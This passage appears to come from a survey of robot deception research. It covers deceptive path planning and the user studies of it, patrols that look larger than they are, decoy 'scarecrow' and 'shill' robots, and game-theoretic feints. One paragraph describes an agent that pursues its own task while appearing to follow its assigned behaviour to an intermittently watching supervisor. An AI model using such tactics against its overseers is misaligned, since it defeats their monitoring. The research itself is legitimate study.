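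- **Ambiguous motion** keeps the difference between the two probabilities as small as possible.

In the second study, 234 people each watched a video of the disc that stopped at one of three moments, then guessed where the disc was going. The program's exaggerated path, the animator's path and a novice's path all misled more people than a straight line did. But by the last moment, 65% of those watching the program's path guessed the goal correctly. The novice's path misled people for longer because the disc hovered around the wrong goal before leaving. Hovering may avoid the problem that Masters and Sardina foresaw, since the disc never quite reaches the false target and so never visibly passes it.

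A third study compared the program's three kinds of motion, with 313 viewers and six stopping points. Exaggerated motion misled the most people, followed by ambiguous and then switching motion. The ambiguous path was designed only to hide the true goal, but it also gave some viewers a false belief. When the disc was moving straight up the middle, a surprising number were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one of the goals.

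Two studies used a physical robot with a jointed arm that reached for one of two bottles. In one, 120 people recruited online judged either an exaggerated reach or a direct one at three stages of the movement. The exaggerated reach was much more misleading. Even after the arm had turned towards the correct bottle, some viewers still thought it was reaching for the other one, and explained the turn as, for instance, a way of getting the hand to the right angle. In a separate study, six people tried to deceive with their own arms, and three of them exaggerated much as the robot had. Another reached directly for the wrong object first, and pointed out that an exaggerated movement would look suspicious in a game.

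In the other study with the physical arm, 12 people played a game in which they tried to snatch the bottle that the robot was about to take. The robot reached honestly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, three attributed the odd movement to the way the arm was built. Afterwards, players rated the robot as a better opponent and trusted it less, and both changes remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also found the robot more engaging, but that change did not remain significant. The study measured players' opinions rather than their mistakes, so the evidence that the physical arm fooled people comes mainly from the online viewers.

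In a final study with the disc, exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round but had lost much of its power by the sixth. (Rivals that learn over many journeys are also the subject of *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026).)

Dragan and colleagues observed that deception takes more energy in layouts where an honest robot can easily show its intentions, though they didn't report the extra distance. Masters and Sardina's formula is consistent with this. If both goals are 10 units from the start, moving them from 6 to 16 units apart lengthens the route up the middle from 12.5 to 14 units. The robot also reveals its true goal earlier, when it is 8 units away instead of 3.

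### Rivals that can intervene

The rivals described so far only watch and guess. If a rival can also block a road or move its defences, misleading it is useful only when the false belief changes what it does. A planner can account for this by using the value of information, which is how much better the rival does because of what it learns. The deceiver then looks for a path from which the rival learns little it can use, even if the path reveals something about the goal. Fang and colleagues list a planner based on a model of enemy interventions among recent extensions of the field.

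Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, study a defender that intervenes throughout an attacker's journey to one of two goals. For every unit of distance the attacker covers, the defender commits one unit of defence to either goal and can't move it later. The attacker wants as little defence as possible at its true goal when it arrives. The defender knows the map and how likely each goal is, but not which is the true one, and it expects that the attacker may try to deceive it.

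Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the defender has a simple best strategy. Call the goal that is likelier in advance goal 1. After each move by the attacker, the defender protects goal 1 with this probability, and otherwise protects goal 2:

new progress towards goal 1 ÷ length of the move

Progress counts only when the attacker gets closer to goal 1 than it has been before. Against this defender, an attacker bound for goal 1 faces an expected defence equal to its starting distance, whatever route it takes, provided it avoids goal 2. It can therefore choose the route that best confuses the defender. An attacker bound for goal 2 can do better.

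Suppose an attacker's true goal is goal 2, and separate roads of length 10 lead from the start to goal 1 and goal 2, which are 6 apart. A junction lies 7 from the start and 4 from each goal. If the attacker takes the direct road to goal 2, it ends up 6 from goal 1, having made 4 units of new progress towards goal 1. The defender therefore puts an average of 4 units at goal 1 and 6 at goal 2. If the attacker goes through the junction instead, its distance from goal 1 falls from 10 to 4 on the first stretch. The defender puts an average of 6 units at goal 1 and 1 at goal 2 during that stretch, then the remaining 4 units at goal 2. The detour adds one unit of travel and reduces the average defence at goal 2 from 6 units to 5.

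If the two goals are equally likely, attackers bound for either can use the junction, and the defender can't tell which goal they are heading for until they have passed it. The defender gets 10 units to the right place when the target is goal 1 and 5 when it is goal 2, for an average of 7.5. A defender that never watched would average 5, and one that knew the target would always get 10. Watching therefore raises the average by 2.5 units, compared with 5 if attackers always took the direct roads.

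When one goal is more likely than the other, the attacker has to randomise. If goal 1 has a 60% chance of being the target, attackers heading for it go via the junction two-thirds of the time and take the direct road otherwise. An attacker on the way to the junction is then equally likely to be heading for either goal.

In the numerical experiments of Rostobaya and colleagues, these strategies did better than earlier ones that optimise only the deceiver's side. How much deception was worthwhile depended on the map and the attacker's position. They did not test the strategies on physical robots.

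### Rivals that look only now and then

*Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* tested its agent in physical trials with a boat and a drone. A supervisor checked on the agent at irregular times within known limits. The agent succeeded at its own task while appearing to behave much as the supervisor expected. This deception was broader than hiding a destination because it concerned whether the agent was following its assigned behaviour.

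A real deceiver also has trouble telling whether the deception is working. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) describes an agent that must arrive by a deadline and stay within a set distance of its planned course, while keeping a passive observer unsure of the goal for part of the journey. The agent relies on its own model of the observer's beliefs. The paper deliberately leaves aside how the agent could check what the observer actually believes, and most deceptive planners have the same problem.

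### Moving false targets and several deceivers

Many planners work out the whole route before the agent sets off, so they have to start again if a goal moves or an obstacle appears. Fang and colleagues developed a planner that chooses only the next few steps, then replans. They tested it in simulation, mostly on a grid of 375 by 375 squares with a three-step lookahead, and assumed a passive rival that expects efficient movement.

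In one experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the true goal in the upper right of the grid while a false target moved down the left side, either slowly or five times as fast. An agent that aimed to be ambiguous stayed roughly the same distance from both, so its path curved as the line midway between them shifted. An agent that exaggerated steered towards the false target before turning back to the true goal. The researchers ran each version 500 times. The deception faded on a schedule set by the designer rather than at a calculated last deceptive point.

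The results consist mainly of maps of where the agents went. They don't include the guesses of a rival, so they show that the planner produces the intended movements but not how long those movements would mislead anyone. In a separate test with an obstacle, Fang and colleagues scored how closely the agent's heading matched the direction of the false target rather than the true goal. By their account, all 500 paths leaned towards the false target. (The printed formula would give such paths a positive score, whereas the accompanying text describes a negative one.)

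Several agents can also deceive together. Fang and colleagues gave two agents a combined 1,500 units of movement, 450 of which they could use for detours. When both agents had the same penalty for detours, their paths were similar. When one agent's penalty was four times the other's, the agent with the lower penalty strayed further from its efficient route. In another simulation, two pairs of robots each carried a rigid bar through a doorway. One pair went directly to door A, while the other headed for door A and then swerved to door B.

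The computation needed for joint planning grows quickly with the number of agents. An agent with four possible moves and a three-step lookahead has 64 sequences to consider. Two such agents whose choices affect each other have 4,096 combinations, and four have nearly 17 million. A planner can discard most of these without examining them, or let the agents plan separately and share only a few details.

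The largest team in these simulations played volleyball. Before a shot, three runners threatened one side of the court, a move meant to draw blockers there, and a fourth kept a path open on the other side. The planner didn't assign the roles in advance, so the runner who kept the path open could change depending on where the others were. The runners reliably formed this pattern, but the simulation had no blockers, so it didn't test whether the pattern would draw them out of position.

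## Robot teams that fake their numbers or lead other teams astray

A team of robots can create impressions that a single robot can't. Arkin's *Misdirection in Robot Teams* takes several examples from military practice, such as making a few robots look like many, staging false displays and pretending to move a whole group. Researchers have studied how a team can exaggerate its strength or lead another team to the wrong place. Some of their methods use movement alone, while others also need robots disguised as something else.

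### Looking like a larger patrol

Talmor and Agmon, in *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017), consider a team of robots that guards the perimeter of a site such as an airport. An intruder can see only part of the perimeter. It expects the robots to stay evenly spaced and turn at the same moment, so it can estimate the team's size from the spacing it sees. On a perimeter divided into 100 segments, ten robots should be ten segments apart. If the intruder sees robots five segments apart, it concludes that there are 20.

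The robots can look like a larger team for a while by crowding into the window, but Talmor and Agmon prove that k robots travelling in one direction at a constant speed cannot keep this up forever. Suppose ten robots try to pass for 20 and the window is 20 segments long. Four of them are in the window at any time and six are out of sight. A new robot has to enter the window every five steps. Even if the six hidden robots queue at the entrance, the last of them goes in at step 30. The robots that have left the window need 80 steps to get back to the entrance, so no robot appears at step 35 and the intruder can see that something is wrong.

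Rearranging the robots doesn't hide how many there are. Each one passes the entrance once per 100-step lap, so ten robots make ten entries per lap, and an intruder that watched for a whole lap could count them.

The team can get round this by speeding up where the intruder can't see it. If the robots travel v times as fast on the hidden stretch, the largest team they can imitate is:

k' ≤ Nvk ÷ (F + Wv)

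If a stretch of 80 segments is hidden, ten robots can pass for 16 by doubling their speed there, or for 21 by tripling it.

### Turning at random

Robots that turn at random can keep up the deception without extra speed, because a robot that has just left the window may soon have to re-enter on the same side, which saves it the trip round the perimeter. Honest patrols also turn at random when the gaps between robots are long, since an intruder could otherwise slip in behind one robot and get through before the next arrived.

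Talmor and Agmon's robot team keeps reserves just outside the window on both sides. The reserves have the same spacing as the robots inside and copy their every move, so a robot is ready to enter whichever way the patrol drifts. The remaining hidden robots move up to fill gaps in the reserve.

A long run of moves in one direction could still exhaust the reserves. When this becomes a danger, the team switches to a planned sequence of moves that looks random. It draws the moves with the usual odds, then alters or reorders a few of them so that every robot in the window finishes where it started, facing the same way. Meanwhile, the hidden robots get back into position. The time they need for this limits the size of the team they can imitate:

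k' ≤ 2Nk ÷ (F + 2W)

With N = 100, W = 20, F = 80 and k = 10, the limit is 2,000 ÷ 120, or 16.7, so ten robots can pass for at most 16. This is the same limit as for robots that double their speed out of sight. (It is only an upper limit. Sixteen robots would have to be 6.25 segments apart, which is impossible if each robot occupies a whole segment.)

The apparent team is always less than twice the size of the real one, and the advantage shrinks as the intruder sees more of the perimeter. Ten robots could pass for 19 if the window covered 5% of the perimeter, but only for 13 if it covered half.

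The planned sequences preserve the average frequency of turns that Talmor and Agmon's intruder expects. An intruder that also studied the order of the moves might notice that the patrol returns to its starting position suspiciously often and never moves in one direction for very long.

The robots in the window are real guards, so an intruder that breaks in there faces a patrol as dense as it looks. The intruder is misled about the stretch it can't see. To pass for 16, the team of 10 needs an average of 3.2 robots in the window instead of 2, which leaves 6.8 instead of 8 for the hidden stretch, a reduction of 15%. The far side loses even more protection because the reserves stay close to the window. Talmor and Agmon assume that the intruder will enter only through the window, and they leave the effect on detection along the hidden stretch to future work, so it is unclear whether the deception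 makes the whole site safer.

### Scarecrow robots

Talmor and Agmon also propose adding "scarecrows", cheap robots that have no sensors but look like real guards and keep their place in the formation. The deception therefore depends on appearance as well as movement.

Suppose the perimeter again has 100 segments and a break-in takes six steps. Ten real guards and ten scarecrows alternate around the perimeter, five segments apart, all moving in the same direction. The intruder can't tell them apart, so it expects a guard to reach any segment before it can break in. Since every entry point looks equally risky, it picks one at random. But the real guards cover only six segments each in six steps, or 60 of the 100, so the patrol catches the intruder 60% of the time.

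Without the scarecrows, the same ten guards would be ten segments apart, and an intruder could always get in behind one of them, so they would have to turn at random. Even then, they would catch fewer than 60% of intruders at the weakest segment, because no guard can visit more than six segments in six steps and any turning reduces that number. The scarecrows improve security in this example as long as the intruder can't identify them. If it could, it would enter just behind a real guard, let the scarecrow pass and never get caught.

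When even the apparent team is too small to march steadily in one direction, guards and scarecrows turn at random together. The intruder goes for the segments where detection seems least likely, and the true chance of catching it there is:

k ÷ (k + s) × the apparent chance

where k is the number of real guards and s the number of scarecrows. If half of the robots are scarecrows, the intruder runs half the risk it expects. For a team of fixed size, each scarecrow that replaces a real guard lowers the detection rate, so what the owner gains is a saving in cost.

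The scarecrows don't change which segments are weakest, so Talmor and Agmon suggest that an intruder that knew about the scarecrows would attack in the same places. This is true if the intruder knows only how many there are. But an intruder that had decided not to attack might change its mind on learning that the risk was half as large.

### Bluffing in a mob

A weak member of a group can exaggerate the group's strength by joining a show of force, as the weak birds do in the mobbing simulation from Arkin's 2012 review. In *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Davis (2012) based the simulation on Arabian babblers.

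The simulation uses a model of dishonesty by the biologist Alan Grafen. In the original version of the handicap principle, animals' signals must be honest when signalling is enough of a handicap to the signaller. Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that the system could remain stable with some bluffing.

In the simulation, bluffing worked best when it made the mob just large enough to drive the predator off, and honesty was best in smaller mobs. But Arkin notes that if the penalty for bluffing were smaller, some deception could reduce deaths even when the predator attacked.

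Whether a bluff is worthwhile therefore depends on what the other birds do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predator flees from six birds and four strong ones are already mobbing it. If one weak bird joins, there are only five, and it has put itself in danger for nothing. If two join, there are six and the predator leaves, so a third would add no protection.

A weak bird may not know how many others will join a mob. Suppose that, when a mob fails, the predator kills 40% of the weak birds that joined and 10% of those that stayed away. The bird should join only if it is more than three times as likely to make the mob large enough as to leave it still too small. If the predator killed only 20% of these bluffers, the bird should join if it is more likely to make the mob large enough than to leave it too small.

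In Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012), Arkin suggests that a threatened robot might pretend that it can fight. A later Georgia Tech article mentions robots that are low on power or out of ammunition. Such robots could join a group's advance just by moving with it, but they would also have to look capable of fighting, which would be hard for a robot that was visibly damaged or slowed by a nearly flat battery.

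### Hiding how a team will divide

A team that can't disguise its size may still be able to hide where it will send most of its members. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) considers a large team that spreads its members among several destinations. An observer knows a few possible divisions, for example 80% at a bridge and 20% at a harbour or the other way round, and tries to work out the real one in time to respond. The observer expects members to take short routes but allows for some inefficiency.

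The planner chooses the team's movements to keep the observer from identifying how the team is really divided. It scores the deception with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This extends deceptive path planning from hiding one agent's destination to hiding the distribution of a whole team, again through movement alone.

### Moving a team from inside

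Some robot teams are easy to displace because every member adjusts to the others. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a surveillance swarm whose robots broadcast their positions and keep moving to divide an area well among themselves. Each robot watches the part that is closer to it than to any other robot. A hostile member can drive the others away from a region just by moving into it.

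In a simple example, four robots watch a corridor 100 metres long, and each moves to the centre of the stretch it watches. They settle 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 metres from one end. If the robot at 37.5 metres is hostile and moves to 50 and stays there, the others shift to about 17, 70 and 90 metres. This leaves the hostile robot alone to watch everything from 33 to 60 metres, where it can let an intruder through. Its broadcasts are truthful, and the others' only mistake is treating it as a guard. It could also stay at 37.5 metres and broadcast a false position, but that would be deception by explicit communication.

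Arkin's group worked on drawing robots to a place instead of driving them away from one. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan compare their method to a woman hurrying away from a stadium. The crowd ignores her until a man nearby hurries after her, and then others begin to follow. The man may be curious or may be her accomplice. In the simulation, the accomplices, called "shills", pose as ordinary members of the crowd, and the robots they help lure away are called "marks".

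- The leader heads for the goal with a little random movement and avoids obstacles. It is the only robot that knows where the goal is.
- A mark wanders near the starting point and counts the robots it can see moving faster than a set speed. It measures speed by how far each robot has travelled in the last ten steps. When the count reaches the mark's threshold, it moves towards the fast robots. If the count drops below the threshold, it goes back to wandering.
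- A shill wanders like a mark until the leader signals to it. It then moves towards any fast robots and, when it can see the leader, towards the leader as well.

The deception works through movement, since the marks receive no message. The robots' appearance is also part of the design, because marks can't tell the shills from one another or from other marks. The leader signals explicitly, but only within the deceiving team.

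### How many shills it takes

Pettinati and colleagues simulated 30 combinations of conditions on a 60-by-240-metre field, with the goal 200 metres from the start. They used four or twelve marks and up to two shills, and placed a small obstacle, a large one or none on the way. A run ended when all the marks were within ten metres of the goal or after 2,000 steps.

In some runs, every mark had a threshold of one or two. In others, the twelve marks had thresholds from one to seven, with one mark at each end of the range and two at each value in between. The table shows the median share of the twelve marks that reached the goal. "Pull" is how strongly the shills moved towards other fast robots.

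| Marks' thresholds | Shills' pull | Obstacle | No shills | One shill | Two shills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Strong | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | Strong | Small | 96% | 96% | 58% |
| 1 to 2 | Strong | Large | 100% | 71% | 67% |
| 1 to 7 | Weak | None | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| 1 to 7 | Weak | Large | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When all the thresholds were low, the leader needed no help. The medians were lower with shills and obstacles, but this may be due to chance, since outcomes varied widely and the differences were not statistically significant.

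Shills made a large difference when some marks were harder to persuade and nothing blocked the way. With two shills, all twelve marks reached the goal in nine of ten runs. The leader could, in principle, have set off the whole group by itself, but this would have taken more rounds of recruitment. If every mark saw every other robot, the leader would attract the mark with a threshold of one, those two would attract the marks with a threshold of two, and so on until all twelve were moving after four rounds. With two shills, three robots are moving quickly at the start. Five marks follow at once, which makes eight fast robots, and the other seven marks join in the second round.

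In the simulation, marks could see only a limited distance, so a slow chain of recruitment had more chances to break. A mark could also join and then drop out when it lost sight of the others. The shills shortened the chain and stayed among the marks, which helped keep enough fast robots in view.

The shills failed when a large obstacle hid the leader. They didn't know where the goal was, so they stalled behind the obstacle with the marks while the leader went on alone. Pettinati and colleagues suggest telling the shills where the goal is or programming them to keep the leader in sight.

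The shills also failed with the more stubborn marks when their pull towards other fast robots was strong. Typically, fewer than a quarter of the marks reached the goal, and the group often stopped just short of it. The formulas help explain why. A shill's attraction to the leader is proportional to the distance between them, up to a maximum range, so it weakens as the shill catches up. The marks behind then pull the shill back with equal force.

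The experiment doesn't show that disguise is necessary. These marks follow any fast robot and cannot become suspicious, so two openly hostile robots moving the same way might have worked just as well. A test of the disguise would need marks that have a reason to distrust strangers.

### Calls, pushing and physical robots

In an earlier version of the work, the shills attracted marks with a call, and another robot pushed from behind like a sheepdog. Neither part is misdirection by movement alone, because the call adds a signal to the movement and the pushing works through fear. With four marks and no obstacle, one shill and one pusher brought every mark to the goal in all 20 simulated runs. One shill alone brought an average of 21%, and a pusher alone scattered the marks and brought none. With twelve marks, the pair moved an average of 46%.

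*Misdirection in Robot Teams* (Arkin, Pettinati and colleagues, 2021), a presentation with the same main title as Arkin's abstract, shows the methods on small physical robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium, a laboratory that other researchers can use remotely. In one set of runs, a leader and one shill drew three other robots across the floor. The group stayed together when the way was clear, but with an obstacle it stayed together in one run and split in another. These runs show that the rules can work on real machines, but there are too few of them to measure how often the rules succeed.

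### Blocking a group that someone is leading astray

Arkin and colleagues also developed a defence, which they call counter-misdirection agents. These robots don't know where the leader is going and can't tell shills from marks. They wander with the crowd until the number of fast robots exceeds a threshold, then stop and watch. Each robot uses what it sees to estimate the group's average position and velocity and work out where to intercept it.

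The calculation assumes that the group will keep moving in a straight line. If c is the group's position relative to the blocking robot, f its velocity and g the velocity the blocker needs, they meet after m seconds when:

c + mf = mg

The blocker's top speed limits g. For example, if the group is 30 metres north of the blocker and moving east at one metre per second, a blocker with a top speed of two metres per second can meet it after about 17 seconds, 17 metres further east.

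When the blocker gets there, it turns black. The marks are programmed to treat black robots as predators and move away from any within 16 metres. The shills and the leader ignore the colour and carry on, so the blocker separates them from the marks. Several blockers spread out to form a barrier across the group's path without sending messages to one another.

Arkin's group ran 50 simulated trials for each condition, with a leader and two shills. The table shows the average share of marks that reached the goal within 360 steps at different levels of randomness in the leader's movement.

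| Blockers | Low randomness (0.2) | Medium (0.3) | High (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 52% | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| Three | 13.9% | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Five | 2% | 10.5% | 25% |

These trials used four marks. With eight marks and low randomness, the shares were 58.6% for one blocker, 22% for three and 4.7% for five. The defence worked slightly less well when the robots kept further apart.

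With one blocker, most trials ended with nearly all the marks at the goal or nearly none, as the very large standard deviation shows. The marks could follow a fast robot up to 30 metres away, almost twice the blocker's range, so they could go round a blocker that had slightly misjudged their path. Extra blockers made up for such mistakes. A zigzagging leader made the straight-line prediction less accurate, and Arkin's group recognised that a deceiver could zigzag on purpose.

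The group also ran three trials on physical robots in the Robotarium, each with a leader, two shills and four marks. Three blockers stopped the marks from reaching the goal. Like the other Robotarium runs, these trials were demonstrations rather than measurements.

The shills use movement to persuade marks to follow, whereas the defence relies on an agreed sign, the colour black, which the marks have instructions to avoid. A hostile robot that turned black could therefore drive the marks anywhere. The blockers could also stop a group that was right to move, because they treat any large, fast-moving group as being led astray. Every trial included a team of deceivers, so the results don't show how often the defence would obstruct an honest leader.

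## What happens when the rival expects to be misled

Shim and Arkin's thief took every long stop as a sign of goods. If the guard visits only empty sites while the thief is watching, a thief that knows about the false patrol can rule out every site it sees the guard visit.

The simplest version of the problem has two sites, one full and one empty, and a thief that does not know which is which. The guard visits one site in full view, choosing the empty one with probability q, and the thief then has time to search one site. A naive thief assumes the guard visited the full site, so it searches there and succeeds with probability 1 − q. An informed thief knows q, so it searches the visited site when q is below 1/2 and the other site when q is above 1/2. Its chance of success is therefore the larger of q and 1 − q.

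| How often the guard visits the empty site | Naive thief succeeds | Informed thief succeeds | Average if 70% of thieves are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three times in four | 25% | 75% | 40% |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 30% |

A guard that always visits the empty site fools every naive thief, but a thief who knows the guard does this will rob the other site. Against an informed thief, the guard can do no better than choose which site to visit by coin toss, and the thief then learns nothing from the visit.

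Usually the guard won't know which kind of thief it faces. If a share s of thieves are naive and q is at least 1/2, the average chance of success is:

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q

Raising q lowers this figure only if s is above 1/2, so constant false visits help only when most thieves are naive. If 70% are naive, constant false visits reduce the average success rate from 50% to 30%, and only the informed thieves succeed. If most thieves are informed, the guard should toss the coin, and then even a naive thief finds the goods half the time.

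In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) reached a similar result for armies that lie about where they will attack. In some of the main cases, rational players exploit players with limited reasoning but are never fooled themselves.

### When there are many sites

The objection matters much less when there are many places to look. Suppose only one of n sites is full. If the guard always makes a false visit, an informed thief can rule out the visited site and guess among the rest, succeeding with probability 1/(n − 1). The guard's best strategy against this thief is to visit every site equally often, including the full one, which reduces the thief's chance to 1/n.

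| Sites | Informed thief succeeds against constant false visits | Informed thief succeeds against the best mixture | Share of naive thieves needed for constant false visits to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | More than 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | More than 33% |
| 6 | 20% | 17% | More than 17% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 5% | More than 5% |

The last column comes from comparing the two strategies. A naive thief never succeeds against constant false visits, so the average success rate is (1 − s)/(n − 1), which is below 1/n whenever s is above 1/n. With 20 sites, the guard loses almost nothing against a thief who understands the trick, and it benefits overall if even one thief in ten is naive.

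These figures assume that the thief sees only one visit. Shim and Arkin's guard keeps choosing among all the empty sites for as long as the thief is in view, and each new stop lets an informed thief rule out another site. With one full site out of six, the thief would know where the goods were after seeing the guard stop at the other five. A guard that expects an informed thief should therefore keep going back to the same false target. However, a naive thief with a memory would search that target once and not return, so the tactic would soon stop working on it.

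### Why an informed rival is right on average

An informed rival can still be wrong on a particular occasion. Suppose the guard in the two-site game visits the empty site 80% of the time. When the guard stops at D, the thief infers an 80% chance that the goods are at the other site. In one case out of five, the goods are at D and the stop has misled the thief.

Those errors can't outweigh the thief's gains from the other cases. On average, the probability it gives to the true site is:

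0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

It would have been 0.5 if the thief hadn't watched at all. Whatever strategy the guard chooses, watching can't lower the average probability the thief gives to the truth, as long as the thief knows the strategy and applies Bayes' rule correctly. At best, the guard can teach the thief nothing, which is what the coin toss does.

Crawford's lecture slides *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) apply similar reasoning to messages between opponents when sending a message does not itself lower the sender's payoff. If a message helped the receiver, it would hurt the sender, who would do better to make it uninformative. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore ignores the message. Yet people do deceive their opponents, which Crawford treats as a puzzle for game theory.

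Hespanha, a control theorist, argues that equilibrium strategies in games between opponents can involve both deception and counter-deception. This is compatible with the limit on average beliefs because misleading moves can sometimes work and sometimes fail, as poker bluffs do.

A deceiver can mislead a rival on average only if the rival doesn't know the deceiver's strategy or can't work out what follows from it. Poor visibility also helps the deceiver, because a rival that sees little learns less and can be confused with less effort. But a rational rival allows for how little it sees, so its beliefs still won't be wrong on average.

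### Feints that use up forces

A false visit carries no penalty in the two-site game, but a military feint uses forces that could have gone to the real target. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) analyses the effect of this difference. In the model, an attacker and a defender have equal forces, and each divides its force between the same two places. In the simplest version, only one place matters and only the attacker knows which. The defender first gets a report of where the attacker seems to be sending more of its force. The attacker wants to outnumber the defender by as much as possible at the place that matters.

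If the defender ignored the report, the attacker would stop wasting forces on feints, and the report would become accurate. In equilibrium, the defender therefore always sends more forces to the place named in the report, even though it knows the attacker may be feinting.

How the attacker should feint depends on how clearly reports show where its forces are. Hendricks and McAfee draw the line at a report that names each place with a probability equal to that place's share of the forces. If 70% of the forces are in one place, the report names that place 70% of the time. When reports are less clear than this, the attacker should feint every time but keep most of its forces for the real target, because a small feint is enough to make the report unreliable.

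When reports are clearer, a small feint achieves little because the report will probably still name the place with the larger force. A large feint every time would also fail, because the defender would assume that the place named in the report was the false target. The attacker therefore has to vary its behaviour, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half of its forces to the false one.

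The table shows the limiting cases for two sides with 100 units each.

| Quality of the report | Attacker's plan | Attackers at the real target | Average number of defenders there | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost worthless | Tiny feint | About 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Almost perfect | No feint | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Almost perfect | Large feint | About 50 | 25 | 25 |

At the dividing line, the attacker has no advantage. It does best when the defender can see almost nothing, but it does worse when the defender's reports are moderately clear than when they are perfect. A clear report is easier to falsify because the attacker only has to send slightly more than half of its forces the wrong way to guarantee a false one.

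If the defender cares only about the average outcome, the attacker has to mix its moves so that the defender's beliefs stay unchanged. When reports are almost perfect, the attacker has to make a large feint half of the time, which is the same as the coin toss in the two-site game.

Hendricks and McAfee give the Normandy invasion as an example of unclear reports. The Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais after the landings. The Allies also sent fake radio traffic and passed false information to known enemy agents, so the deception didn't rely on behaviour alone. Their example of a large feint in plain view is a play in American football in which the blockers and running backs all go one way and the quarterback jogs the other way with the ball.

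When the thief can see the guard well, the situation is closer to the football case. By analogy, the guard should mix completely honest patrols with completely false ones, and a few stray visits to D would help little.

### Rivals that know only the averages

A rival can have accurate information about a deceiver's habits and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a guard makes 90% of its visits when no thief is around, always to the full site, and the other 10% in front of a thief, always to the empty site. A thief that has a complete record of the visits, but doesn't know which ones a thief saw, will conclude that a visited site is full 90% of the time, even though every site it sees the guard visit is empty.

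Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) base *Towards a Theory of Deception* on mistakes of this kind. In their model, rivals know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not in each one. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a situation affects what people do. They illustrate it with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids look for white paws and listen for a soft voice, which are usually good tests, but they forget that they have told the wolf what the tests are.

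The main example is a two-round game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. The table shows what the deceiver wins in each round.

| Deceiver's move | Rival plays L | Rival plays R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 |

Two fully rational players would choose at random with particular odds, and the deceiver would win an average of 70/9, or about 7.8, over the two rounds. Now suppose half of the players in the deceiver's position are simple types that always play U, while the others are clever and play U in the first round and D in the second. The rival knows that simple players always play U and that clever ones play it half of the time, but it doesn't know that the clever ones always play U first.

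When the rival sees U in the first round, it works out the chance that it is facing a simple player:

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The correct answer is still 1/2, because both types open with U. The rival now expects another U with probability 5/6 and plays R, which limits its loss to 3 if the player does choose U. The clever player chooses D and wins 7, for a total of 12. Against a rival that knew the plan, the same moves would win only 3.

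To set up the trick, the deceiver accepts 5 in the first round, when B would have won 5.5. Building a reputation helps in this game only because the rival makes a mistake. A fully rational rival can hold its average loss to 7.8 whatever the deceiver does.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested a similar tactic on people. Some of the senders wanted to mislead the receivers, and one period mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, these senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, which earned more on average than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who hadn't yet caught the sender lying were no more cautious in the key period. The results fitted a model in which three quarters of the subjects reasoned from averages. The experiment used statements rather than movements, so it is only indirect evidence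 about false patrols. Still, a thief that has found goods after each of the guard's last five stops could wrongly trust the sixth.

### Patrols against an intruder that knows the plan

Some defenders plan for a rival that knows everything about them. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) gives the example of four robots that circle a 100-metre fence at one metre per second. If they stay evenly spaced and never turn round, a robot passes each point every 25 seconds. An intruder that needs 20 seconds to get through can start just after a robot has passed and be sure of success.

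The robots can prevent this by turning round at random. At every step, they all go straight on with probability p or turn together with probability 1 − p. Agmon and colleagues calculate the chance of catching an intruder at each point for every value of p, then choose the value that makes the lowest of these chances as high as possible. An intruder that knows p and the robots' current positions still can't find a safe place to enter. But if it needs less than about 13 seconds to get through, there will always be some point the robots can't reach in time, whatever the value of p.

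The drawback of this protection is that turning round wastes time. In *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, Agmon, Sadov and colleagues work through a case with 12 segments between neighbouring robots and an intruder that needs 11 steps.

| Patrol | Chance of detection at the weakest segment | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Never turns | 0% | 91.7% |
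| Turns at random | 42.9% | 57.5% |

As in the two-site game, the best strategy depends on how many rivals understand it. The patrol that never turns works best against an intruder that picks a segment blindly and worst against one that knows the routine. If some intruders know everything and the rest know nothing, random turning does better than never turning once more than about 44% are informed.

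Agmon and colleagues then asked 68 computer science students to play the intruder against simulated robots. When the players saw only a still picture, the patrol that never turned caught the most intruders. It still caught fewer than the theory predicted, because the players didn't choose at random. In the 12-segment case, 28% of them picked the one safe segment, perhaps because they could see which way the robots were facing.

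When the players had watched for five seconds, a compromise patrol that turned only occasionally did best overall. When they had three minutes and could see whether each attempt succeeded, the patrol with the most random turning did best. The players needed only about 30 seconds to learn to exploit a patrol that never turned. That patrol then caught about 20% of intruders, even in settings where it should have caught over 90% of those that chose blindly.

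This kind of random patrol hides the robots' next move without suggesting a false one. It therefore has no trick for the intruder to see through, unlike the patrols that Talmor and Agmon designed to look larger than they were.

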